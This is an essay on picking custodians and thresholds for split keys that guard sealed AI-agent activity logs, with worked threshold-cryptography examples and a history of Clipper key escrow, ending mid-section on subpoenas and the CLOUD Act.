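# Choosing Who Holds the Key Shares to Sealed AI Agent Records, and How Many Must Agree to Open Them

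## What a sealed agent record is and what splitting its key achieves

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that acts on someone's behalf by sending emails, placing orders, changing databases and handing tasks to other agents. A sealed record is an encrypted log of what an agent did, which people agree to leave unread unless a stated condition arises, usually a dispute. Anyone who holds the whole decryption key can break that agreement at any time, so the parties may prefer to split the key among several custodians, which are people or institutions that each hold one share. A single share reveals nothing about the key. The custodians of a key form its committee, and a fixed number of them, the threshold, must act together before anyone can read the record.

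The parties who set up a committee of custodians have to choose its members and its threshold (the number who must agree to open a record). If the threshold is too low, somebody may read a record without cause, and if it is too high, the record may stay shut when a court needs it. Hardly anyone has measured how such committees perform on agent records, so the evidence comes from the theory of threshold cryptography and from other keys that people have split or entrusted to someone (encrypted elections, the internet's root keys, government key escrow, digital-asset custody). The stakes in each of those settings differ somewhat from those in a dispute over what an agent did.

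Suppose a manufacturer in one country runs a purchasing agent and a supplier in another runs a sales agent. The agents negotiate an order for machine parts, but when the parts arrive, the firms disagree about what price and delivery date the agents agreed to. The agents' records would probably settle the dispute, but they also show the highest price the manufacturer would have paid and the lowest the supplier would have accepted. The firms therefore need custodians acceptable to both, who will open the records of this order if the dispute is real and keep them sealed otherwise.

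### What a record contains and who wants it hidden

The manufacturer runs the purchasing agent, so it is the agent's operator. The supplier, on the other side of the dealings, is the counterparty. For the sales agent, the roles are reversed.

A record that can settle a dispute has to be detailed. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, give every agent action eight fields:

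- the action that the model proposed
- the automatic checks that ruled on it
- any human approval, with the approver's identity
- the command that actually ran
- what changed as a result
- the documents and tool outputs that the agent drew on
- the versions of the code involved
- who delegated the task, and with what authority

They leave out the model's reasoning, partly because providers may forbid customers from logging it. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) divides a run more finely, into fifteen types of entry, including file events, network calls and a note of each secret removed.

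In the order dispute, the approval field would show whether anyone at the manufacturer agreed to the price. The results field would hold any internal price list the agent had looked up, which the manufacturer does not want the supplier to see. The supplier also wants the manufacturer's log to stay sealed, because it contains the supplier's offers and the supplier has no say over who reads it.

Logs also capture information that nobody meant to record. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) searched 102,233 raw records from 45 sessions of a coding agent for strings shaped like credentials, such as access tokens, private-key headers and passwords. It found them in 1,326 records, spread over 16 sessions. Only 44 of those records were human prompts. In the rest, the agent was mostly repeating the strings in its own messages (654 records) or passing them to tools (628). There were far fewer actual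 secrets, since only 208 matches were high-confidence tokens and only 5 of those were distinct. Every session came from one developer's workstation, so the share of sessions affected can't be generalized to other agents, and a purchasing agent will handle different secrets from a coding agent. Still, the five tokens show that handing over an entire ordinary log can be dangerous.

One remedy is to keep sensitive matter out of the log. Khan and Kumar K S do this in their own system, which stores no message content, and the same search found no credentials in it. Another is to store only a hash, a short fingerprint of the data. In Oswal's *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026), the permanent log holds a hash of an action's full details, so anyone who later produces the details can prove they are the originals. Neither remedy helps when the only party with the originals stands to lose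 by producing them. A fingerprint of the manager's approval does little for the supplier if the manufacturer says it can't find the approval. Sealing is meant for that case because it preserves the contents and stops access to them from depending on one interested party.

### Who can decrypt in the designs of 2026

Encryption alone does not achieve this because, as Oswal objects, whoever holds the key can still read the contents. For an audit log, that is normally the party being audited. Most agent-record designs published in 2026 leave this problem largely unsolved.

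*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) goes furthest in taking the record out of the operator's control. Its proposed protocol, Sello, has the service that an agent calls write a receipt of the call, sign it, encrypt it to the public key of the agent's owner and publish it in a public log. An operator who hosts the agent for the owner cannot forge the receipts, and only the owner can read them. If the owner loses the key, all past receipts become permanently unreadable, and Figuera puts key escrow (leaving a spare key with someone else) out of scope for the first version. An owner who expects to lose a dispute could also decline to decrypt the receipts. Since the receipts contain hashes of inputs and outputs, an opened receipt can confirm a document only if someone still has the document.

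The Agent Flight Recorder explicitly addresses disputes between organisations. It encrypts the contents of each event under a separate key. The software derives that key from a key for the whole batch of events (an "epoch"), which it derives from a single master secret. In an audit, the operator hands over only the keys to the events in question. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that this works for a cooperative audit, but that an auditor who obtains the epoch key, for instance by subpoena, can read the entire epoch. Hashes on a public blockchain let an outsider check that a disclosed event is unaltered, but the operator still decides whether to disclose it. If every copy of the encrypted contents is lost, the hashes prove only that a log once existed.

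NovaFabric uses "seal" differently, to mean a signature, a trusted timestamp and an entry in an append-only log. These expose tampering with the record but do not hide its contents, and software removes recognised secrets before anyone shares it. The "key custodian" that Seyedkazemi Ardebili describes holds a signing key. The danger there is that someone could validly sign a record of something that never happened, and no later check would catch it. Splitting a decryption key does not reduce that danger, because the committee holding the shares can only open what the recording software put in.

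The nearest thing to a committee is in *TRUST* (2026), a framework for auditing AI services. It encrypts each step of a system's reasoning with a separate key and distributes the keys by a threshold scheme, so that a colluding minority cannot obtain them. An auditor receives the keys to the assigned step and the steps immediately before it. These auditors read their portions routinely, whereas custodians of sealed records should expect to open very few. The cryptography works for both jobs, but we may learn little from constantly busy auditors about custodians who wait years for a request.

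### Sealing and opening a record

With a committee in place, a record goes through four steps.

1. The recording software generates a fresh random key for this record alone and encrypts the record with it.
2. The software encrypts that record key to the committee's public key, stores the result beside the encrypted record and deletes its own copy of the record key.
3. When someone asks for an opening, each custodian decides whether the agreed condition holds. A custodian who agrees uses its share to compute a partial decryption of the record key.
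4. Whoever collects enough partial decryptions combines them into the record key and decrypts the record.

The custodians take no part in the first two steps, so an agent can seal thousands of records a day without involving them. Because step 1 uses a fresh key, each opening exposes only one record, whereas the Flight Recorder's epoch key would expose a whole batch. Step 2 relies on the operator's software to delete the plain copies, but the operator generally knows what its own agent did anyway. The committee gives others a way to find out, under the agreed condition, without the operator's consent.

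A custodian can also send a wrong answer. *Maximal Extractable Value (MEV) Protection on a DAG* (2022), which uses threshold encryption to hide financial transactions until their order is fixed, notes that one bad partial decryption makes the result fail unless the scheme lets others verify each answer. In the schemes that allow this check, a wrong answer has the same effect as no answer, and everyone can see who sent it.

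Custodians also have to check that a ciphertext is valid before they start decrypting it. *Threshold Cryptosystems Secure against Chosen-Ciphertext Attacks* (Fouque and Pointcheval, 2001) points out that the attacker may be one of the decrypting servers and could learn something by sending the others invalid ciphertexts. The sealing software can bind a label to the encrypted record key, giving, for example, the order number and the condition for opening, so that nobody can replace the label without making the ciphertext invalid.

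### Splitting a key three ways

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) introduced the usual way to split a key. For a threshold of two, each share is a point on a straight line. It takes two shares to determine the line, because infinitely many lines pass through any single point.

Suppose the secret is 7. The person who deals the shares picks a random slope, say 3, which gives the line f(x) = 7 + 3x. This line crosses the vertical axis at the secret. The three custodians receive the line's heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. If custodians 1 and 3 meet, they can see that their heights differ by 6 over a distance of 2, so the slope is 3. Subtracting 3 from 10 gives the height at x = 0, which is 7. Any other pair can recover the secret the same way.

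With ordinary numbers, a single share would reveal something about the secret. If the slope is a positive whole number, a custodian who holds 10 knows that the secret is below 10. Shamir's scheme therefore uses remainders after division by a prime. Modulo 11, the shares become 10, 2 and 5. Custodians 1 and 3 compute 5 − 10 = −5, which is 6 modulo 11, halve it to get the slope 3, and subtract that from 10 to get 7 as before. Custodian 1 alone learns nothing, because for each possible secret from 0 to 10 exactly one slope gives the share 10, and the dealer was equally likely to pick any slope.

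Higher thresholds need polynomials of higher degree. *Truth, Justice, and Secrecy* (2025) describes the general scheme, in which the dealer picks a random polynomial of degree at most t − 1 whose constant term is the secret, and gives each of n parties one point on it. Any t points determine the polynomial, and t − 1 or fewer reveal nothing about the secret. Cryptographers call this a t-of-n rule. An access rule specifies every group that can open a record, and t-of-n is the simplest kind.

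### Opening a record without rebuilding the key

When the two custodians in the example rebuilt the secret, the computer they used held the committee's whole private key from then on. Even if they were justified in opening that one record, the computer could now open every other record that anyone had sealed to the key.

Threshold decryption avoids this. The following example shows how, using the same three shares and ElGamal encryption, a standard public-key scheme, with arithmetic modulo 23.

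The committee's private key is 7. Its public key is 13, the remainder when 2⁷ = 128 is divided by 23. The record key is 9. To encrypt it, the software picks a random number, 3, and computes a mask of 12, the remainder when 13³ is divided by 23. It then stores 2³ = 8 and the masked record key, 16, which is the remainder when 9 × 12 = 108 is divided by 23.

To open the record, custodians 1 and 3 each raise the stored 8 to the power of their share, modulo 23. Custodian 1's share is 10, which gives 3, and custodian 3's share is 5, which gives 16. These results are called partial decryptions. Each pair of custodians has a pair of fixed weights that turn its shares back into the secret. For custodians 1 and 3 the weights are 7 and 5, since 7 × 10 + 5 × 5 = 95, which equals the secret, 7, modulo 11. Whoever combines the partial decryptions doesn't need the shares, and instead raises each partial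 decryption to the power of its custodian's weight and multiplies the results. Modulo 23, 3⁷ × 16⁵ is 12, which is the mask. Dividing the masked key, 16, by 12 modulo 23 gives the record key, 9.

Nobody computed the private key at any point in the opening, and the mask 12 unlocks this record only. (Numbers this small protect nothing, of course. Real keys come from ranges far too large to search.)

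For a committee that will serve many disputes, threshold decryption is the better choice. Rebuilding the key is simpler and may do for a key that protects a single record, since the machine that rebuilds it could open nothing else with it. Threshold decryption is also moving towards common specifications. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, called for designs in which several parties jointly sign, decrypt or generate keys while the private key stays split (Brandão and Peralta, 2026, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*). The results must be interchangeable with those of the ordinary, unsplit method. NIST scheduled a third round of 24 preview talks for September 30 and three days in October 2026, with full submissions to follow. The call is meant to build up reference material, so a committee that starts now will choose its scheme without a finished NIST threshold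 standard.

In the example, the dealer knew the secret and could have kept it. The custodians can do without a dealer by generating the key jointly. Each custodian draws a random line and sends every custodian, itself included, the line's height at the recipient's number. Each then adds up the heights it has received. These totals are points on a new line, which is the sum of all the private lines. The new line crosses the axis at the sum of all the private starting points, which no custodian knows. Each custodian also publishes a value derived from its own starting point, and these values combine into the committee's public key. The custodians publish further values so that the others can catch anyone who sends inconsistent heights. In 2001, Fouque and Pointcheval cited existing methods of this kind for the main families of public-key encryption. A committee that doesn't generate its key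 jointly has to trust whoever made the key as much as it would have to trust a sole key holder.

### Wrongful openings and lost openings

A committee can fail in two ways. A wrongful opening occurs when someone reads a record even though the agreed condition has not been met, because t or more shares were misused, stolen or extorted. A lost opening occurs when the condition has been met but nobody can read the record, because fewer than t custodians can or will act.

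Under a t-of-n scheme, up to t − 1 dishonest custodians can pool everything they hold and still learn nothing about the key. Up to n − t custodians can die, go bankrupt or stop responding, and the rest can still open the record. A blocking group is a set of custodians large enough to prevent every opening, and the smallest has n − t + 1 members.

| Access rule | Colluding custodians it survives | Absent custodians it survives | Smallest blocking group |
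|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 2-of-3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3-of-3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3-of-5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 4-of-5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The number of colluders and the number of absentees that a committee can tolerate always add up to n − 1. Raising the threshold by one therefore protects against one more colluder but one fewer absentee. Only a larger committee can improve one tolerance without reducing the other. Even then, the new custodian must be as honest and reachable as the existing ones, because the likelihood of each failure depends on those qualities as well as on the number of custodians.

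A dishonest custodian can leak its share on one occasion and refuse to act on another. To withstand d such custodians, a committee needs a threshold of at least d + 1 and at least d more members than the threshold, so at least 2d + 1 members. A 2-of-3 committee can withstand one dishonest custodian, and a 3-of-5 committee can withstand two. Shamir described this arrangement in 1979. The key stays recoverable and secret even after about half the shares are destroyed and a thief has seen all but one of the rest. With 3-of-5, that means two shares destroyed and two of the remaining three exposed.

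Sealed records also need a rule for erasing key shares, because a wrongful opening stays possible for as long as t shares and a copy of the record exist, even decades after the last claim could be brought. *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (2026) includes such a rule in its scheme for collecting signatures in secret and publishing the names only if enough people sign. A group of trustees holds the split key. As well as the two conditions above, that at least t trustees stay available and fewer than t collude, the scheme requires them to erase their shares if the campaign fails. They hold a separate key for each campaign, so they can destroy it when the campaign ends. A committee with one permanent key cannot erase its shares for one old order without losing access to every other record, so it would do better to change keys at intervals and erase the old shares once the last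 possible claim has lapsed.

The scheme requires only that enough shares be combined. It does not test whether a dispute exists, so any two custodians on a 2-of-3 committee can open the manufacturer's record whenever they both choose, for any reason. It also cannot detect whether two custodians have the same owner, use the same cloud provider or must obey the same court, any of which could put both shares under one party's control.

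## The candidates: courts, regulators, operators, counterparties and independent trustees

All shares are mathematically alike, so the safety of a committee depends on what its members would want to do with theirs. The parties need to know what each candidate would gain from a wrongful opening or from refusing a proper one, and what it would lose if caught. They also need to know whether it has the staff and equipment to guard a share, and whether it will still exist when someone asks for the record, which may be years later. In England, for instance, a party can generally sue over a contract for six years after the breach.

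### Operators and counterparties

The manufacturer has little to gain from a wrongful opening of its purchasing agent's record, since it generally knows what its own agent did. It also has the most to lose if the supplier reads its price limit. This makes it the committee member most likely to refuse if someone tries to bribe or trick the committee into opening the record. But it may refuse a proper opening just as firmly. If the record shows that a manager approved the disputed price, the manufacturer's easiest defence is to keep the record shut.

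A court can punish this to some extent, because judges in many countries may assume that evidence a party withholds would have hurt its case. But a party can hide its refusal by saying that it lost its share when it replaced a server, and the supplier may find that hard to disprove.

The supplier's incentives are roughly the reverse. It could learn from the record how much the manufacturer was willing to pay, which would help it in later negotiations. It would rarely refuse a proper opening, because it is usually the party asking for one, though it might if the log shows that its own sales agent promised the earlier delivery date. If the manufacturer catches the supplier reading records, the supplier will probably lose a customer and may face a claim for breach of confidence. Those losses matter much more to a supplier that wants repeat orders than to one that is about to leave the market.

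The roles swap for the sales agent's record, so each firm has a reason to block the opening of one record and to peek at the other. If both firms hold shares, the harm this can do depends on the threshold.

Large firms are usually better than small ones at guarding a share. In the 1990s the US government wanted companies to leave spare encryption keys with outside agents. *It Came From Planet Clipper* (Froomkin, 1996), a law professor's history of that effort, reports that large multinationals with their own security staff told the government they would rather hold their own keys. Froomkin expected that many smaller firms would feel safer with outside professionals.

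A firm may also go bankrupt before its dispute ends. An insolvency administrator then controls its share and must raise as much money as possible for the creditors. The firm has no future business left to protect, so the fear of losing it no longer restrains how the administrator uses the share.

### Courts

A judge has no use for the price limits of a machine-parts manufacturer and doesn't care which firm wins. Courts also outlast almost every company that appears before them, and they have long experience with confidential evidence. They can inspect documents in private, restrict who sees them and punish anyone who breaks the restrictions.

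A clerk could still sell a share, or a hacker could steal it. In January 2021, after an apparent breach of its electronic filing system, the US federal judiciary told litigants to file highly sensitive documents on paper or on a device such as a thumb drive, and began storing them on stand-alone computers. A court could keep a share offline in the same way, but someone would then have to fetch it for every opening. Court staff who leak a record may lose their jobs or go to prison, but the manufacturer may recover nothing, because many legal systems shield courts from claims for damages.

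Courts have little to gain from refusing a proper request to open a record, and are more likely to delay it than refuse it. If the supplier needs to know within a week whether to ship the next batch of parts, a three-month delay has the same effect as a refusal.

It may be harder to get a court to take a share in the first place. Courts normally act in cases brought before them, but a custodian must accept its share before the software seals the first record, when there is no case and may never be one. Without a statute or court rule creating such a service, a court has no obvious basis for joining a committee. Firms in different countries often agree to settle disputes by arbitration instead of in court. An arbitral tribunal forms for one case and then dissolves, so it can't hold a share in advance, but the institution that administers the case could. The International Chamber of Commerce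 has run such an institution since 1923.

The same judge may also order an opening and then supply a share, because the agreed condition for opening a record will often be a court order. An applicant who misleads the judge then gets both the order and a share, and the other custodians will probably take the order as proof that the condition has been met. The court's share does help against custodians who collude without an order, but it adds no second opinion on whether an order was right.

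A partial remedy is to give the share to the court's registry. The registrar can't overrule the judge, but can check that the order is genuine and covers the record. The registrar can also wait until the time for an appeal has passed, because a successful appeal can't undo an opening.

### Regulators

Unlike most other custodians, regulators have legal powers over logs. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, AI systems in high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, must record events automatically. The companies that provide and use these systems must keep the logs for at least six months, and providers must give authorities access to them on a reasoned request. The European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties to December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. That proposal led to the Act's 2026 amendments, so the amended text is the place to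 check when the duties take effect.

These duties don't apply to the order for machine parts, because the Act does not list ordinary purchasing as a high-risk use. Even where they do apply, six months is far shorter than the time a party has to bring a contract claim. The duties also cover only logs under the company's control, and the Act does not specify whether a company controls a log that it can't decrypt without a committee.

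An authority that holds a share has less need to give reasons for opening a record, because it already has part of the key. It may also supervise other committee members, such as a trust company, and be able to pressure them for their shares. A competition authority could then search thousands of sealed negotiations for signs of price-fixing, and a tax authority could look for undeclared sales. Officials might believe that such searches serve the public, which makes the searches harder to deter than theft. If a court later finds a search unlawful, the authority may lose the evidence, but the official who ordered it will rarely be penalised personally.

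A regulator gains little from refusing a proper request to open a record, unless the record would embarrass it, for instance by showing that it had approved a faulty agent. It might also treat a private dispute over machine parts as a low priority. Most regulators can guard a key share well, and they tend to last for decades. But their rules can change with the government, which was the main objection to the two agencies the US government chose to hold the Clipper chip's keys.

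### The Clipper chip's two escrow agents

The National Security Agency developed Clipper, a chip for encrypting telephone calls, and the Clinton White House authorised it in April 1993, according to *Clipper (The Escrowed Encryption Standard)*, a page of course material. So that police could still carry out wiretaps, the government would keep a copy of every chip's key, with two "escrow agents" each holding half. Kammer (1994), in *Statement of Raymond G. Kammer*, told the Senate that the agents were NIST, the Commerce Department agency where he was deputy director, and the Treasury Department's Automated Systems Division.

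The split was simpler than Shamir's. Denning and Smid (1994), in *Key Escrowing Today*, explain that a computer generated one random string for the key and another for the first agent's half. It then made the second agent's half by comparing the two strings bit by bit, writing 0 where they matched and 1 where they differed. If the key is 1101 and the first half is 1011, the second half is 0110. Comparing the two halves the same way gives back 1101. Neither half alone reveals anything about the key, so both are needed (a 2-of-2 rule), and either agency could block every opening.

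To get a key, police with a wiretap first used a special machine to read the chip's serial number from the intercepted call. They then sent both agents the serial number and a certificate stating who they were, what legal authority they had for the wiretap and when it expired. A government lawyer had to confirm this. In *Statement of Jo Ann Harris* (1994), Harris testified for the Justice Department that the agents would send their halves on receiving a proper request. Neither agent would reconsider whether the wiretap was justified, since that was for the courts that authorised wiretaps. Splitting the key protected people against theft from one agency or a corrupt officer there, but a false certificate that deceived one agent would probably have deceived the other.

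Each release also exposed more than one conversation. Froomkin notes that police who had a chip's key could decrypt all later calls on that chip, whoever was on the other end. The rules required police to erase the key when the wiretap expired, but the first version of the decryption machine made them do this by hand. If each sealed record has its own key, a released key cannot open other records, so custodians do not have to rely on anyone's promise to erase it.

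Guarding the halves took a lot of work. Denning, an outside reviewer of the programme, and Smid, its manager, describe the precautions in detail but don't estimate how well they would work. Officers with security clearances kept the halves in safes that took two people to open. They carried the disks in numbered, tamper-evident packages, which they inspected before and after each journey. Losing either half would have made a key unrecoverable, so each agency kept four copies of its half, two at its main site and two at a backup site. Because one agency controlled all four, the copies protected against a fire but not against the agency refusing to release its half.

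The programme also kept the key halves separate from the means of using them. The agents' officers had no decryption machine, and according to Kammer the agents stored only serial numbers and key halves, not the names of the chips' owners. A committee for sealed records can copy this by keeping the encrypted records away from the custodians. Colluding custodians would then also have to obtain the record they want to read.

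NIST's *Responses to Questions from the Senate Subcommittee on Technology and the Law* (1994) discusses an estimate of $14 million to set up the escrow facilities and $16 million a year to run them. Custodians of sealed records should need far less money. Each of Clipper's escrow agents stored half of the key for every chip, sent officers to watch the programming of new chips and had to answer police requests day and night. A custodian with one share and few requests can do without most of that, but it still needs a second site and a rule that no employee can access the share alone.

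Most of these precautions did not address some critics' objection that both agents sat in the executive branch. Froomkin pointed out that Congress had never enacted the release procedures. The agencies had issued them as internal rules, without the usual public comment, and could change them at any time, perhaps without telling anyone. However secure the safes were, a president could therefore have obtained both halves by a lawful order.

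Leahy (1994), in *Statement of Senator Patrick J. Leahy*, opened the Senate hearing by warning that two federal agencies would hold the keys before any wiretap order existed. He doubted that foreign buyers would want such a chip, and cited a poll in which 80 percent of Americans opposed the programme. (The poll was about Clipper as a whole, so it can't show how many people objected to the two agents in particular.)

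People whose calls the government wrongly decrypted would also have had little recourse. The attorney general's procedures disclaimed any intention to give them rights. Froomkin concluded that these people could sue the wiretapper but apparently not the escrow agents, even if the agents had been negligent or had broken their own rules.

Harris replied that the administration had looked for agents who had experience with sensitive material and computers, could respond around the clock and were seen by the public as reliable. The administration argued that executive agencies made sense "especially to get the system up and running", and that the Treasury division was not part of any law enforcement agency. It added that electronic logs would allow later audits and that the Justice Department would make sure police followed the procedures.

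In June 1994 NIST added that a working group was examining possible agents outside the cabinet departments. The following month, Vice President Gore accepted in a letter to a member of Congress that a new system must allow private agents as one option. He also wrote that agents should be strictly liable if they released keys without legal authority, so a victim would not have to prove carelessness. Leahy (1994), in *Statement of Patrick Leahy on Vice President Gore's Clipper Chip Letter*, answered a day later that he saw no change in policy, since the administration still supported Clipper for telephones.

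The safeguards Harris described guarded mainly against dishonest officers and careless agencies. They did not guard against an order from the president, which could have covered NIST, the Treasury and the Justice Department's auditors. Private agents would have been harder to command, but Gore offered them only for future systems.

Froomkin thought Congress could solve the problem fairly simply by passing a well-drafted statute, as he wrote in *Re: Your editorial in the 10/14 PCWeek* (1996), a message to an internet mailing list. A statute would at least have stopped a president from changing the rules quietly and alone. The nearest equivalent for a private committee is a contract that no single party can amend and that requires notice to everyone before a change takes effect.

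According to Froomkin, Clipper failed because the public refused to buy or use it. The choice of agents was only one of its problems. The encryption method was secret, and people could get other strong encryption to which the government held no key. Denning and Smid report that, as of September 1994, the agents had not released any operational keys. Clipper is therefore evidence about which custodians people will accept, but it can't be used to estimate how often such custodians would open records wrongly.

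### Independent trustees

As it became clear that Clipper would fail, the administration turned to a plan that allowed private agents. Froomkin lists what the first version left open:

- what security precautions an agent had to take
- who would pay if an agent lost a key, or if a hacker or corrupt employee got hold of one
- whether an agent was liable for obeying a warrant that looked valid but wasn't
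- when users could act as their own agents

A contract with a trustee for sealed records has to settle the same points. The third is easy to overlook. If the trustee acts in good faith on a forged court order, either the trustee or the manufacturer has to bear the loss. A trustee that bears it will check orders more carefully, but may also charge more or hesitate over genuine orders.

In December 1995 the government proposed requirements for agents. Each would have to employ someone with a secret-level security clearance, provide a credit reference and carry insurance against professional errors. Agents in the United States would also have to be mainly US-owned. Froomkin thought that few companies, unless they were fairly large, could meet these requirements and act as their own agent. A committee for sealed records does not need government clearances, but it has good reason to ask about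 insurance, finances and ownership.

The trustees of sealed records could be closer to ordinary escrow agents than Clipper's agencies were. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) explains that in ordinary escrow, the parties can see all the terms and the law imposes obligations on the agent. Froomkin considered "escrow" the wrong word for Clipper because the arrangement benefited law enforcement and not the people on the telephone. The owner of a chip couldn't get its key back from the agents.

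An independent trustee has no stake in the price of machine parts, so it gains from a wrongful opening only if someone pays it. Suppose the trustee earns €2,000 a year from the committee, and the supplier offers it €50,000 to help open the manufacturer's record. Losing the fee would not deter it. It has to fear losing something larger, such as its licence or its other clients, and there has to be a fair chance that the manufacturer will find out.

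Froomkin saw no reason to believe that a private agent would have enough money to compensate a company for the release of its trade secrets. Insurance against errors helps when an employee sends a partial decryption by mistake, but it may not cover a trustee that took a bribe.

Trustees also differ in what might tempt them to refuse a proper opening, and in how long they last. A trust company looks after other people's property for a living and can probably guard a share well, but it may want to keep the manufacturer as a customer for its other services.

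An audit firm is used to confidential records but has the same conflict if it audits one of the parties. Staff at Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest audit firms, shredded documents about their client Enron even though doing so risked ruining the firm. A US jury convicted the firm in June 2002 (the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005), and by the end of that August it had given up auditing public companies. A committee that included Andersen would have had only a few months to replace it.

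Universities can last for centuries, but the research group that agrees to hold a share may dissolve when its professor moves. Making the share the duty of a permanent office, such as the university archive, would be safer. Universities also take money from companies, so the parties should ask which companies fund the one they are considering. A non-profit that campaigns for privacy would probably resist wrongful openings, but it might also resist some proper ones. Many non-profits depend on grants that last a few years, and may struggle to pay for a second site or a replacement when their only technical employee leaves.

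The independence of all these trustees depends heavily on who pays them and who appoints them. If the manufacturer pays a trustee every year and can dismiss it at will, the trustee risks its income whenever it helps open a record that hurts the manufacturer. The pressure is weaker if the money comes in advance, or from both sides, and if no single party can dismiss a trustee.

Joint appointment would also help, but it is hard to arrange for agents. A purchasing agent may agree an order with a new supplier's agent within five minutes of meeting it. The supplier can't help choose custodians who received their shares two years earlier. It can only check the list of custodians before negotiating and walk away if it doesn't trust them. A trade association or online marketplace could give suppliers more say by appointing one committee for all its members, with buyers and sellers each electing some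 of the custodians.

### Trustees of several kinds

Every kind of custodian has some weakness, so it makes sense to choose committee members who are unlikely to fail for the same reason. In 1992, the year before Clipper, the MIT cryptographer Silvio Micali made an early proposal for spreading a key among several trustees. In his "fair cryptosystems", users create their own private keys, split them into pieces and give each piece to a different trustee. Police with a court order can then collect the pieces. A user could defeat the scheme by handing over worthless numbers, so each trustee checks its piece before the user's public key goes into service.

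The small ElGamal key from the earlier example, with private key 7 and public key 13, illustrates the check. The user chooses three pieces that add up to 7 modulo 11, say 3, 5 and 10, and gives one to each trustee. The user then publishes 2 raised to the power of each piece, modulo 23, which gives 8, 9 and 12. Each trustee does the same calculation for its own piece and compares the result with the published value. Anyone can multiply the three published values to get 864, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23 and so matches the public key. The trustees now know that their pieces are genuine and belong to this key, although none of them has seen the private key. This version needs all three trustees to open the records, but Shamir's method allows a similar check with a lower threshold.

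Clipper's key-splitting was close enough to Micali's that he claimed it fell under his patents, and NIST took a licence. But Clipper's users had to trust a government computer to make their keys, while users of Micali's scheme would make their own. His scheme also allows more than two trustees, and the mathematics doesn't require them to work for the government.

Micali also described trustees who could help with decryption without learning whose key was involved. This would prevent an audit firm from shielding its own client. But a custodian of sealed records usually needs to know whose record it is opening to judge whether there is a dispute. Trustees without that knowledge would suit only a committee that leaves the judgement to someone else.

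The case for choosing custodians of different kinds is most explicit in work on reporting crimes. Arun, Kate and colleagues (2020), in *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows*, start from victims and witnesses who will accuse a powerful person only if others do so too. An allegation escrow keeps each accusation secret until enough people have accused the same person of the same thing. If a single organisation runs the escrow, some users will have a reason to distrust it:

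- Students or employees may doubt that their university or company would deal honestly with an accusation against one of its own leaders.
- A commercial escrow may depend on its funders, and its long-term security is uncertain.
- A government escrow may be unable to resist senior people in law enforcement or the judiciary.

Arun and colleagues split each allegation among several organisations, which can come from different administrative, political and geographic domains, so that one adversary will find it hard to attack a majority of them at once. In a conference talk, they named non-profits, educational institutions, government bodies and companies as candidates. Organisations in different countries would also answer to different courts.

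The design uses a bare majority, which for five organisations means a 3-of-5 rule. But checking whether two allegations match without reading them takes all five, because the organisations have to multiply numbers that they hold only as shares. One organisation that stops cooperating can therefore halt the matching, though the others can tell which one it was. Opening a sealed record does not involve this multiplication, so it does not need all five.

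The allegation escrow also has the advantage that software can check its condition for disclosure, which is a count of matching entries. Custodians of sealed records may instead have to decide whether a dispute is genuine, and people from very different institutions may disagree about that in good faith. A more varied committee could therefore be slower or more divided, even though it is harder to corrupt.

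Arun and colleagues built a prototype but report no use by real accusers. Project Callisto, a service for reporting sexual assault, provides the evidence from practice. It had been adopted by 13 universities with over 100,000 students. Survivors who visited its website were five times as likely to report the crime as those who did not, and the average delay before reporting fell from 11 months to 4. Those who visited may already have been more willing to report. Callisto was also a single organisation that people had to trust, so its figures can't show whether splitting the information among several organisations would have attracted more users.

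### The five kinds compared

The entries in this table are judgements based on the incentives and cases above, not measurements.

| Custodian | Gain from a wrongful opening | Gain from refusing a proper opening | Loss if caught | Ability to guard a share | Expected life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Very little, apart from bribes to staff | Very little, but delay is likely | Staff may lose their jobs or go to prison; the court may owe no damages | Good with sealed evidence, less certain with digital keys | Very long |
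| Regulator | High if the record helps its investigations | Low, unless the record would embarrass it | Evidence and reputation; officials rarely pay personally | Usually good | Long, but its rules may change with the government |
| Operator | Almost none for its own agent's record | High if the record would hurt its case | Adverse inference in court, unless it can plausibly say that it lost the share | Good in large firms, poor in many small ones | Uncertain, especially during a serious dispute |
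| Counterparty | High, because the record reveals the operator's limits and plans | Usually low, but high if the record favours the operator | A customer, and possibly damages for breach of confidence | Good in large firms, poor in many small ones | Uncertain, especially during a serious dispute |
| Independent trustee | Whatever someone will pay | Depends on who pays and appoints it | Licence, clients and reputation, if it has them | Good in trust companies, uneven in universities and non-profits | Centuries for some universities, a few years for some non-profits |

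## Jurisdiction: who can force a custodian to act and who can stop it

Custodians must obey the law where they operate. A state that can compel t custodians can open every record it has a copy of, even if each custodian is honest and would rather refuse, and a state that can forbid n − t + 1 custodians from helping can keep every record shut. Critics of Clipper worried about compulsion because one president could command both escrow agencies. A private committee runs the same risk if its members answer to the same courts.

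Suppose the manufacturer and the supplier use a 2-of-3 committee, with two custodians in the manufacturer's country. A prosecutor there suspects the manufacturer of bribery and requires both custodians to help open the records of the order. Those records also contain the supplier's offers, and the supplier may never hear of the demand. If the firms agreed to open records only for disputes between themselves, opening them for the prosecutor is wrongful under their agreement, even though it is lawful.

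A lot depends on whether the prosecutor can ask for a custodian's key share, which helps to open every record sealed to the committee's key, or only for a partial decryption, which helps to open one record.

### Subpoenas and the CLOUD Act

A subpoena is an order to testify or to hand over documents or data. A company present in the United States must produce records in its "possession, custody, or control" wherever it keeps them, according to a Justice Department official quoted by the law professors Swire and Daskal. If a trustee has a New York office that can fetch a share from a disk in Zurich, a US subpoena can probably force the trustee to hand it over. A subpoena can't compel a company that operates only in Europe, they write, because US courts have no jurisdiction over it.

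The CLOUD Act of 2018 confirmed the same rule for companies that carry communications or offer storage and processing to the public. In 2016, an appeals court had ruled that Microsoft did not have to hand over emails it stored in Ireland. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) explains that Congress was settling that dispute.

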